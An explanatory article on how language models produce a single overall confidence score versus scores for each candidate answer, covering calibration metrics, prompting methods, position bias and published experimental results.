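# Per-candidate confidence scores and a single overall confidence score in language models

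## What is the difference between one overall confidence score and a score for each candidate?

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, picking each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Its wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones, so developers and researchers often ask for a confidence score alongside the answer. This score, usually a number between 0 and 1 or a percentage, is meant to show how likely the answer is to be right. Software can use it to decide whether to look something up, hand the question to a larger model or a person, or decline to answer. Readers can use it to decide what to double-check.

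There are two common ways to ask a language model for confidence scores. A user can request one answer and a score for it. This score is the *overall confidence*, meaning how likely that answer is to be right. Or the user can request scores for several possible answers. Each possible answer is a *candidate*, whether the user listed it or the model came up with it, and its score is a *per-candidate confidence*. A program can then sort the candidates by score and return the top one, which may differ from the answer the model gave first. This is called *re-ranking*. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) includes the full text of both kinds of prompt, which differ by only a few words. One asks for an answer with a confidence between 0 and 1, and the other asks for the k most likely answers with a confidence for each.

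### An invented example

Suppose a user asks a model for an obscure actor's birth year and its confidence in the answer. The model replies "1980, 85%". In a new conversation, the user asks the same model to score the candidate years in one prompt, and it gives 1980 50%, 1982 30%, 1990 10% and "another year" 10%.

The scored list includes a runner-up, so the user knows which other year to look for in a reference work. It also shows the margin between candidates, which here is 20 points between 1980 and 1982. If the list had 1980 at 50% and 1982 at 49%, the top score would be the same, but the choice would be close to a coin toss. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) uses this margin, the top candidate's probability minus the runner-up's, to decide which questions a small model should pass to a larger one, giving higher priority to questions with smaller margins. The list also makes it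 possible to change the answer, since re-ranking would have returned 1982 if that year had scored highest. A low overall confidence score can only warn the user that 1980 may be wrong, without suggesting another year.

The score for 1980 also fell from 85% to 50%, although the model had no new information about the actor. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) suggests that this happens because a model that gives a single score can focus on its top answer, whereas a model that divides 100% among several candidates has to assign some of it to the others. The 50% score isn't necessarily more accurate. The actor either was born in 1980 or wasn't, so comparing the accuracy of the two methods requires a large set of questions.

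Scoring each candidate takes more computation than giving one overall score. In the example, the difference is a few dozen tokens, but many systems first sample several full answers and then score them. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) used only four candidates per question, partly because the computation needed to generate them grows linearly with their number. *Score × Decoder* (Cheng, Lin and Yang, 2026) used 100 candidates per question, and its best scoring method needed an extra run of the network for each one.

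Scoring each candidate also requires a carefully prepared list. If "1980" and "born in 1980" both appear, they split the probability that belongs to one answer, so *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) merges compatible wordings before asking for scores. It also adds a "None of the above" option in case every listed answer is wrong. "Another year" serves the same purpose in the birth-year list, though a program cannot return it as an answer. Finally, re-ranking can replace a correct first answer with a wrong one.

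### Where the numbers come from

Two basic methods produce most of the scores. In *verbalized confidence*, the model writes its score as a number or phrase. Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced this method in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022). They trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to follow its answers to arithmetic problems with a confidence such as "61%" or "Medium". The other method, *P(True)*, comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues. They showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and used the probability the model assigned to (A) as the score.

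P(True) usually ignores every token except the two options:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(A)}{p(A) + p(B)}$$

If the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to A (true), 0.20 to B (false) and the rest to other tokens, P(True) is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. This calculation requires access to token probabilities, whereas verbalized confidence works with any model that outputs text.

Either method can produce an overall confidence score or per-candidate scores. A user can ask for one written percentage or for four, and a program can compute P(True) for 1980 alone or for each year in turn. When P(True) is computed separately for each year, the scores can sum to more than 1. A model might assign 0.8 to "1980 is correct" and 0.7 to "1982 is correct", even though the actor has only one birth year.

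*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes both methods as well established and tests current models with them. However, verbalized numbers can be high even when the answer is wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this known weakness on three recent open models in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They sampled ten responses to each question in a large mathematics set. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and the numbers clustered at the same few high values for wrong answers as for right ones. An "85%" next to a birth year may therefore reflect little more than the model's tendency to write numbers of that size.

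### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two senses. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often answers are right. For example, about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be right. *Discrimination* is how reliably right answers get higher scores than wrong ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts 82 major metrics for calibration and related properties. Research on language models mostly uses three measures, two of which appear in that review.

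The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. With $N$ answers sorted into groups, where group $b$ holds $n_b$ answers,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $c_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

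$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - c_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. The third measure, *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer scores above a randomly drawn wrong one. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains that it is computed as the share of all pairs of a right and a wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

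Suppose a model gives ten answers, each with a confidence of 0.9, and six are right. The answers form one group with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, so the ECE is 0.3. Each right answer contributes a squared error of 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, so the Brier score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. If a developer notices the overconfidence and changes all ten scores to 0.6, the ECE drops to 0 and the Brier score drops to (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. AUROC stays at 0.5 because all 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied both before and after the change. The new scores still don't help a user tell which four answers to distrust.

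Two more ways of scoring the same ten answers fill in the picture:

| Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 for five answers (four right), 0.4 for the other five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 for the six right answers, 0.7 for the four wrong ones | 0.34 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The scores in the last row separate right from wrong perfectly but have the worst ECE in the table. The Brier score reflects both calibration and this separation. Lane decomposes it into reliability, minus resolution, plus uncertainty. Reliability is the squared version of the calibration gap. Resolution measures how far accuracy in the groups departs from overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on how many answers are right, and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for these ten. Changing 0.9 to 0.6 removes a reliability penalty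 of 0.09 and leaves resolution at zero. The scores of 0.8 and 0.4 have a resolution of 0.04, which lowers the Brier score to 0.20.

Real systems show the same pattern. *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, a 2026 review of eight years of language models, includes a test on 100 majority-vote answers, 62 of them right. Predicting 62% for every answer gave a Brier score of 0.236. A score built from signals that take little compute, such as the winning answer's share of the vote, reached 0.147 with an AUROC of 0.833, and 47 of the 50 answers it rated most confident were right. However, the same small set of answers was used for both fitting and testing. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares written confidence, consensus in the model's behaviour and a signal from the model's internals. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037,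 too close to tell apart, yet the consensus signal had more than twice the resolution of the written one. The figures for each signal pool somewhat different questions, so the size of this gap is less certain than its existence.

Training can also push a model towards the second row of the table. When Wang and colleagues trained one of their models with a reward for calibrated confidence, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model had learned to shift its scores among a few values it used often, which improved calibration on average without separating correct answers from incorrect ones. An ECE reported without a measure of discrimination is therefore weak evidence that a score is useful.

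### Confidence before and after answering

"Overall" can refer to two different quantities, depending on when the model gives the number. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write them as two probabilities. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the model's reasoning, $\hat{y}$ its answer, and $c = 1$ if the answer is right. Then

$$p_{\text{question}} = P(c = 1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{answer}} = P(c = 1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

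The overall confidence score is the chance, estimated before the model answers, that it will get the question right. A candidate's score is the chance that a particular answer is right. Suppose a model is asked ten times for the birth year of an actor born in 1982, and it says 1980 five times, 1982 three times and something else twice. The ideal confidence before answering is 30%, the model's success rate on the question. Once the model has written an answer, the ideal confidence in it is close to zero for "1980" and close to 100% for "1982". Finlay and colleagues therefore train the overall score to match the share of sampled answers that are right, and each candidate's score to match whether that answer is right.

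The score predicted before any answer is proposed also dates from 2022. Kadavath and colleagues called it P(IK), for "I know", and trained models to predict it using 30 sampled answers per question as training data. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a small predictor attached to a model produced a confidence score in 25 to 44 milliseconds when it read only the question. Waiting for the full response took tens to hundreds of seconds, but gave a substantially lower ECE and a higher AUROC.

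The effect of asking for confidence after the answer rather than before depends on the task. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a percentage before they answered, telling them not to attempt the problem, and again after showing them their own answers. On trivia, GPT-5.4's ECE barely changed, from 0.195 to 0.194. On mathematics, Claude's AUROC rose from 0.50, which is pure guessing, to 0.79. Apparently a model can recall a fact, or fail to, without working anything out, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem becomes clear only when the model attempts it. On logic puzzles, however, Claude's ECE worsened from 0.34 to 0.47 after it saw its answer. An earlier paper by Kale, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), tested the same two models and five open ones. It found generally modest gains from asking afterwards, with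 the largest also in mathematics.

Overall confidence in the strict sense is computed after the model has answered, since it concerns that answer. A per-candidate score can also be computed only once there is a candidate. P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, can be estimated before any answer is proposed. A P(IK) of 30% might prompt a system to search the web, but it doesn't indicate whether 1980 or 1982 is the better answer.

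### Choosing an answer and reporting on it

A system may need a confidence score both to choose among answers to one question and to help a user decide whether to trust the chosen answer.

Only the order of the candidates' scores matters when choosing between them. Scores of 50, 30 and 10 for the three years lead to the same choice as scores of 99, 98 and 97. The relevant measure is *within-question discrimination*, which is how often a right answer outscores a wrong answer to the same question. The usual AUROC does not measure this because it pools answers to different questions.

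The level of the confidence score also matters when deciding whether to report an answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule in which a right answer earns 1 − τ points, a wrong one loses τ, and declining to answer earns nothing. The threshold τ is higher when mistakes are more serious. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p(1-\tau) - (1-p)\tau = p - \tau$, so answering is better than declining only if $p$ exceeds τ. With τ at 0.7 in the birth-year example, a system that uses the overall score of 85% for 1980 answers, while a system that uses the 50% from the scored list declines, although 1980 is the top answer for both. If such answers are right half the time, the system that answers loses 0.2 points per question on average.

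A developer can avoid some of this dependence on the level by setting the threshold from past results. The scores must still be comparable across questions, though, as Cheng and colleagues point out, choosing between candidates doesn't require this. Adding 20 points to every candidate on one question doesn't change which one is chosen, but it can push a bad answer over the threshold. If a person reads the number as odds, it must also be calibrated. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, recommends a method with strong discrimination for a threshold and one with good calibration for a number that clinicians will see. The study's best method for discrimination was among the worst calibrated on several models.

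Kapikiran and colleagues measured the difference between how well a score chooses an answer and how well it indicates whether that answer is correct. In one of their methods, the model sees its four sampled answers as a multiple-choice question, and the probability of the letter it picks is also used as the confidence score. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, this gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 an accuracy of 73.6%, compared with 65.0% for a single answer. But the same score barely distinguished correct chosen answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.51. They then kept the chosen answers and replaced the score with one obtained by separately asking the model whether the chosen answer was a good one. Accuracy stayed at 73.6%, since the answers were the same, and AUROC rose to 0.64. Replacing the score improved AUROC in five of six combinations of model and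 question set. The exception was the small Ministral-3-3B on TruthfulQA, where AUROC fell from 0.56 to 0.51.

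## How is a language model made to score each candidate?

### Getting the candidates

In a multiple-choice test, the user supplies the candidates. The model usually generates them for an open question, such as the actor's birth year. A developer can ask for a list of candidates in one prompt, or ask the same question many times and collect the different answers. A developer who controls how the model picks its tokens can also use *beam search*, in which a program extends several partial answers at once and keeps only the few most probable after each token.

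Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, sampled four answers per question, mainly from Google's PaLM 2. They also tried asking for several different answers in one reply, but these answers were worse than those sampled one at a time. Current models may not have this weakness.

Sampled answers often repeat. Exact copies are easy to detect, but a program also has to recognize different wordings of the same answer. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to judge whether two answers meant the same thing. When a program merges such answers, it should add up their counts, because each answer's share of the samples is already a score. The *self-consistency* method returns the most frequent answer, with its share as the confidence.

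### Written scores for a whole list

*Top-k prompting* means asking the model, in a single prompt, for its k most likely answers and a probability for each. For the birth year, the prompt might be "Give your three best guesses and the probability that each is right, and nothing else." The model might reply with 1980 at 0.6, 1982 at 0.3 and 1990 at 0.2, and the program returns 1980. The prompt doesn't require the probabilities to total 1 or less, and here they total 1.1.

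More recent prompts let the model reason first. The one in *Probability is Not Enough* asks for step-by-step reasoning, then two guesses with confidences in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. Asking for more guesses doesn't seem to help the model find the right answer. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) varied the number of guesses they asked for from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a multiple-choice test. Accuracy was 71.6% with two guesses, 71.2% with four and 69.5% with as many guesses as the question had options.

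In the one-reply prompt that Tian and colleagues used, each probability comes right after its guess, so the model writes the probability for 1980 before it has written 1982. In their two-stage version, the model gives only its guesses in reply to the first prompt, then gives the probability of each in reply to a second prompt in the same conversation. The model has therefore written all three years before it writes the first probability, but this requires a second call.

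Wang, Ma and Liu instead ask for a full probability distribution. Their prompt allows fewer than five answers, requires "None of the above" as an extra entry, and tells the model that the confidences must sum to 1. The reply might be 1980 at 0.5, 1982 at 0.25, 1990 at 0.1 and "None of the above" at 0.15. A program could also *normalize* the top-k reply by dividing each number by the total of 1.1, which gives 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. Normalizing never changes which candidate comes first, but asking the model for a distribution can change the order because the model has to compare the candidates as it assigns the numbers.

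### The "none of the above" entry

Without this entry, the probabilities of the listed years must sum to 1. When Wang, Ma and Liu removed it from their prompt for open questions, Qwen3-4B's ECE rose from 0.33 to 0.50 and its AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.60. The changes were smaller for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with ECE rising from 0.10 to 0.13 and AUROC falling from 0.72 to 0.69. A stronger model more often lists the right answer, which may be why it depends less on the extra entry.

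A "none of the above" entry helps only if the model uses it. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", and their models chose it too rarely, even after seeing 20 worked examples. The models that Wang, Ma and Liu tested in 2025 tended to give it more probability when their confidence in the top answer was low, although the trend was uneven.

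### Each candidate scored alone

Here the program sends a separate prompt for each candidate year, such as "Question: when was the actor born? Proposed answer: 1982. Is this answer true or false?" It then computes P(True) for that year.

In practice, several tokens can stand for the same reply, such as "True", "TRUE" and "True" with a space in front. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, pools them. Let $\ell_v$ be the model's raw score for token $v$ (its *logit*), $T$ the set of tokens that mean "True" and $F$ the set that mean "False". For a question $q$ and a candidate $a_i$,

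$$P(\text{True} \mid q, a_i) = \frac{\sum_{v \in T} e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_{v \in T} e^{\ell_v} + \sum_{v \in F} e^{\ell_v}}$$

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.40 to "True", 0.20 to "True" with a space, and 0.20 to "False". Pooling the two forms of "True" gives a score of 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. A program that left out the form with a space would compute 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67.

If the interface returns only text, the program can ask the model to write a percentage, or repeat the true-or-false question and use the share of "true" replies as the score. Tian and colleagues used ten samples, so their scores moved in steps of 0.1. P(True) computed by repeated sampling can agree closely with P(True) computed from token probabilities. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, the average score of Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, on questions with one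 right answer was 79.3% from repeated sampling and 79.2% from token probabilities.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested a prompt that lists five sampled answers as brainstormed ideas, then asks whether one particular answer is true. This method falls between scoring candidates separately and scoring them together, because the prompt includes the alternatives but each candidate still needs its own call.

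### Lettered lists

The program can instead present the years as a multiple-choice question: "When was the actor born? A: 1980. B: 1982. C: 1990. D: another year. Reply with one letter." It ignores which letter the model would write and reads the probabilities of all four. With $\ell_{c_i}$ as the logit of the letter attached to candidate $a_i$, the score is a *softmax* over the valid letters, which turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

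$$P(a_i \mid q) = \frac{e^{\ell_{c_i}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\ell_{c_j}}}$$

One call to the model scores the whole list. Each candidate's score is the probability of its letter divided by the total for all the letters. If A has 0.45, B 0.27, and C and D 0.09 each, the total is 0.90 and the scores are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1.

The interface must return a probability for every letter, and some interfaces don't. In 2023, Ren and colleagues could get probabilities for only the five most likely tokens from OpenAI's GPT-3. Several of these were often forms of the same letter, such as "A" with and without a space, so the probability of "E", their "none of the above" option, was missing.

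A model can also score the text of each answer instead of its letter. Phalod adds up the log-probabilities of an option's tokens, or averages them, and applies a softmax to the results. The sum tends to favor short answers because each extra token can only lower it. The average is meant to correct for this.

### Pairs and small groups

A prompt for a pair might be "Which is more likely to be the actor's birth year, 1980 or 1982?" Four candidate years make six pairs. The program runs every pair and counts how often each year wins, or averages each year's probabilities if the model outputs them.

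The program can split a long list of candidates into small groups and ask the model to score one group at a time. If the scores sum to 1 within each group, scores from different groups aren't directly comparable. For example, 1980 might get 0.5 in a group that includes 1982, while 1990 gets 0.8 alongside very unlikely years, even if 1980 is more likely than 1990. To deal with this, the program can ask the model to compare the group winners in a further round. Tournament methods extend this to many rounds.

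### How many calls each procedure takes

The table gives the number of scoring calls for N candidates, and for 16 candidates with groups of 4.

| Procedure | Calls | N = 16, K = 4 | Works with text only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k prompting, one reply | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Top-k prompting, two stages | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Full distribution | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Lettered list | 1 | 1 | No |
| Each candidate alone | N | 16 | Yes for written percentages, no for P(True) from token probabilities |
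| All pairs | N(N − 1)/2 | 120 | Yes |
| Groups of K, one round | N/K | 4 | Yes |

A second round between the four group winners raises the total in the last row to five calls. Estimating P(True) from ten text samples for each of the 16 candidates would take 160 calls. If the candidates come from repeated sampling, generating them takes another 16 calls.

The number of calls only roughly indicates how much compute and time a method takes. A P(True) call produces a single token, while a model may write pages of reasoning before a top-k reply. Calls for separate candidates can run at the same time, but the second stage of two-stage prompting has to wait for the first.

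### Position bias

A model's choice can depend on where a candidate appears in the list. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues showed this in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) by moving the right answer to the same position in every question. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 74.2% on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, when the right answer was always C, and 60.9% when it was always D.

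Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points:

| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The first column is more relevant to lettered lists, because the model can't reason before answering when a program reads the letter probabilities straight after the question. These figures are for English, and in Chinese GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning.

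Overall accuracy can also stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reversed the order of the answer options in 1,700 difficult questions. GPT-6.1-sol's choice changed on 10% of them. It went from right to wrong on 56 questions, from wrong to right on 62, and from one wrong answer to another on 52, so its total score rose by only six.

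A model can answer differently when it gets the same prompt twice, so not every change is due to the order. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) attributes the changes in its tests to this randomness. Shuffling the options of law school admission questions changed 0.5–6.2% of answers for leading models of 2025 and 25–30% for small ones, with gains and losses about equal. That balance is weak evidence of randomness. A model biased towards one letter would show it too, because shuffling moves right answers towards that letter about as often as away from it. The paper's finding that no letter was chosen significantly more often than the others is better evidence.

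Repeating the same prompt separates the two causes more directly. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) does this for Jev, a model that returns probabilities for the candidates in a request. When Jev received the same 493 comparisons of two statements again, it picked the same winner 98.6% of the time. Swapping the two statements changed the winner in 8.5–8.8% of pairs, so order mattered. Song and colleagues likewise found that Jev lost far more correct answers when they reordered the options than when they repeated the request.

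The bias may come from an option's letter or from its place in the list. Zheng and colleagues attributed it mainly to the letters, because removing them reduced the bias in most cases. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) showed three newer models the options of legal questions without the questions, and found that place mattered more than letter. Relabelling the options therefore does not reliably remove the bias.

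### Shuffling and averaging

The usual remedy is to score the list in several orders and average the scores that each candidate receives. If $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of orders and $P_o(a_i)$ is the score of candidate $a_i$ in order $o$, then

$$\bar{P}(a_i) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|} \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} P_o(a_i)$$

Suppose a model scores two candidate years, giving 0.60 to 1980 as option A and 0.40 to 1982 as option B. After the options are swapped, 1982 gets 0.56 as A and 1980 gets 0.44 as B. The averages are 0.52 for 1980 and 0.48 for 1982, so most of 1980's original 20-point lead came from being listed as option A.

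Four candidates can be listed in 24 orders, and 16 can be listed in about 21 trillion. Zheng and colleagues therefore rotate the list so that each candidate appears once in every position, which takes N calls for N candidates instead of N!. Rotating a lettered list of 16 takes 16 calls, the same number as scoring each candidate alone, where there is no list order to affect the scores. Splitting the 16 into four groups of four and rotating each group also takes 16 calls per round, while asking about every pair in both orders takes 240.

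Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction that needs less computation. They assume that the probability a model gives a letter is proportional to its general bias toward that letter times the probability it would give the attached answer without that bias. A program estimates the bias by rotating the options on a small share of the questions, such as 5%, then divides the scores on the remaining questions by it. This method requires token probabilities. For interfaces that return only text, *GYROval* (2026) concludes that changing the order of the options is the only workable remedy. A program can average the written scores over the orders, or take a vote if the model returns only a choice.

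Averaging over candidate orders may not improve accuracy enough to justify the extra calls. When Ren and colleagues averaged over all orders in 2023, PaLM 2's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 58.3% to 58.9%, and they kept the single order for their other tests. Song and colleagues found modest gains from a vote over eight orders with Jev, but even the answers that won all eight votes were often wrong. Averaging removes the effect of position, but it can't correct what the model learned wrongly, such as the actor's birth year.

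## Does asking for several scored answers make confidence better calibrated?

Asking a model to score several answers usually lowers the score of its top answer, as it did for 1980 in the birth-year example. Language models tend to be overconfident, so the lower score is often closer to the model's actual accuracy. Calibration improved in most of the experiments below, but it often got worse on easy questions, and it also got worse on hard mathematics. In some cases, a developer could have achieved most of the improvement by rescaling a single score.

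### Considering the opposite

The idea comes from psychology, where Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston proposed "considering the opposite" in 1984 as a way to correct social judgments. Tian and colleagues cited their paper in 2023 when they asked models for several guesses. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues describe getting people to reflect on why they might be wrong as one of the most useful general remedies for bias.

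This might work on a model for two reasons. Naming 1982 brings evidence for 1982 into the text, which the model then takes into account when it scores 1980. The scores for the years also have to add up to 100%, so a higher score for 1982 leaves less for 1980. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites a parallel finding from psychology, published in 2010, that people become less overprecise when they have to assign a probability to every interval in a range of values.

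The two explanations predict different results. If naming alternatives brings in new evidence, the scores should separate right answers from wrong ones better, which would raise AUROC. If the model only divides the same 100% among more answers, the scores should fall but stay in roughly the same order.

### The first tests, in 2023

Tian and colleagues tested five older models: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They compared asking for one guess and its probability with top-k prompting for two or four guesses. The questions came from SciQ (science exams), TruthfulQA and TriviaQA (trivia). The table compares one guess with four. The scaled Brier score is explained below.

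| Model | SciQ, ECE | SciQ, scaled Brier score | TruthfulQA, ECE | TriviaQA, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.234 → 0.065 | 0.214 → 0.209 | 0.389 → 0.203 | 0.068 → 0.054 |
| GPT-4 | 0.201 → 0.056 | 0.165 → 0.185 | 0.350 → 0.198 | 0.024 → 0.041 |
| Claude 1 | 0.265 → 0.151 | 0.247 → 0.226 | 0.440 → 0.372 | 0.049 → 0.075 |
| Claude 2 | 0.204 → 0.048 | 0.201 → 0.216 | 0.345 → 0.274 | 0.072 → 0.072 |
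| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.196 → 0.105 | 0.239 → 0.229 | 0.386 → 0.231 | 0.071 → 0.069 |

Asking for four guesses lowered the ECE of every model on SciQ and TruthfulQA, often by more than half on SciQ. On TriviaQA, the models were already well calibrated with one guess, and asking for four made little difference or worsened calibration. These ECE values may not be comparable with those in other papers, because Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average "(squared)" error.

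They also measured what was left of the gain after *temperature scaling*, a standard correction that adjusts all of a model's confidences with one number, β. For an answer that is either right or wrong, a confidence $p$ becomes

$$\tilde{p} = \frac{p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + (1-p)^{\beta}}$$

With β at 0.5, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and one of 0.8 becomes 0.67. Any positive β keeps the scores in the same order, so the correction can't improve discrimination. Tian and colleagues chose β on a fifth of the questions and measured the results on the rest.

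After this correction, ChatGPT's Brier score on SciQ was 0.214 with one guess and 0.209 with four. Across the five models, asking for four guesses instead of one changed the score by between -0.021 and +0.020, with three models improving and two getting worse. Scaling alone also lowered ChatGPT's one-guess ECE from 0.234 to 0.084. Most of the gain on SciQ therefore came from rescaling, which a developer could have done with one guess and a few hundred questions with known answers. Asking for four guesses still helps developers who don't have such questions, because it requires no fitting.

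The result on TruthfulQA looks more substantial. The scaled Brier score fell for four of the five models, including from 0.322 to 0.284 for ChatGPT, although GPT-4's rose from 0.227 to 0.245. Temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it, so on such difficult questions it can't fully correct a model that is confident and usually wrong.

The paper also reports an "AUC", which is easy to mistake for AUROC. It is the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, the share of questions that the system answers, starting with the ones it is most confident about. This area depends on how many answers are right as well as on how well the scores rank them. A model that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer the same score gets an AUC of about 0.8 but an AUROC of 0.5. ChatGPT's AUC on TruthfulQA fell from 0.545 with one guess to 0.455 with four. This could mean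 that the scores ranked the answers less well, that fewer answers were right, or both.

### When accuracy changes too

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), Xiong, Hu and colleagues tested five models on eight sets of questions. The models mostly gave confidences between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, whether the answer was right or wrong. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating how people talk about confidence.

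They then compared several prompts. Top-k prompting gave the best results overall on GPT-3.5. On GPT-4, the most consistent improvement came from showing the model its answer in a new conversation and asking how likely it was to be right. No prompt was best on every set of questions. The GPT-3.5 figures below compare top-k prompting with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, one answer and one confidence:

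| Questions | ECE, one answer | ECE, top-k | AUROC, one answer | AUROC, top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 0.397 | 0.167 | 0.522 | 0.589 |
| Business ethics | 0.300 | 0.124 | 0.560 | 0.733 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 0.220 | 0.140 | 0.598 | 0.613 |
| Working out dates | 0.234 | 0.261 | 0.574 | 0.742 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.101 | 0.196 | 0.548 | 0.585 |

Top-k prompting lowered the ECE on law, ethics and common sense but raised it on the two tasks that involve calculation. However, the top-k prompt differs both in asking for more answers and in not asking for step-by-step reasoning. Such reasoning makes models much more accurate at arithmetic, and higher accuracy alone can lower the ECE of an overconfident model. In an extreme case, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning solved 93.6% of the GSM8K problems and wrote 100% next to every answer. Its ECE was only 0.064,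 even though its scores contained no information about which answers were wrong.

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) reports a much larger improvement, but it has the same problem. Chhikara gave six models the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA, first on their own and then with four options to choose from. The options were the right answer and three plausible wrong ones written by GPT-4o-mini. With the options, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037, but its accuracy also rose from 35% to 73% because the right answer was on the list.

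A rough calculation suggests that most of the improvement came from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For GPT-4o, average confidence was about 0.80 without options and must have been between 0.70 and 0.77 with them, so it fell by 3 to 10 points while accuracy rose by 38. For the smaller GPT-4o-mini, average confidence fell only from about 0.83 to 0.79, while accuracy rose from 8% to 47%.

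The models in this experiment also gave one answer with one confidence in both conditions, so the experiment tests the effect of seeing candidates, not of scoring each one. A list that the model wrote itself would often lack the right answer, and the model's accuracy would not double.

### A full distribution over the answers

In November 2025, Wang, Ma and Liu published a comparison that largely avoids this problem. All three of their prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. The first then asked for one answer and its confidence, the second for two guesses, as in top-k prompting, and the third for the full distribution described earlier. In most of their tests, accuracy was nearly the same for all three prompts, so differences in ECE mainly reflect the confidence scores.

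They used three multiple-choice tests: MedQA (medical exams), MedXpertQA (much harder medical questions) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). They also used two datasets without answer options: HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and MedCaseReasoning, which requires a diagnosis. The table shows averages over the three multiple-choice tests for the four models in their main comparison.

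| Model | ECE: one score | Two guesses | Distribution | AUROC: one score | Two guesses | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.425 | 0.393 | 0.202 | 0.658 | 0.655 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.313 | 0.302 | 0.171 | 0.656 | 0.645 | 0.680 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.241 | 0.195 | 0.143 | 0.689 | 0.707 | 0.733 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.136 | 0.648 | 0.734 | 0.760 |

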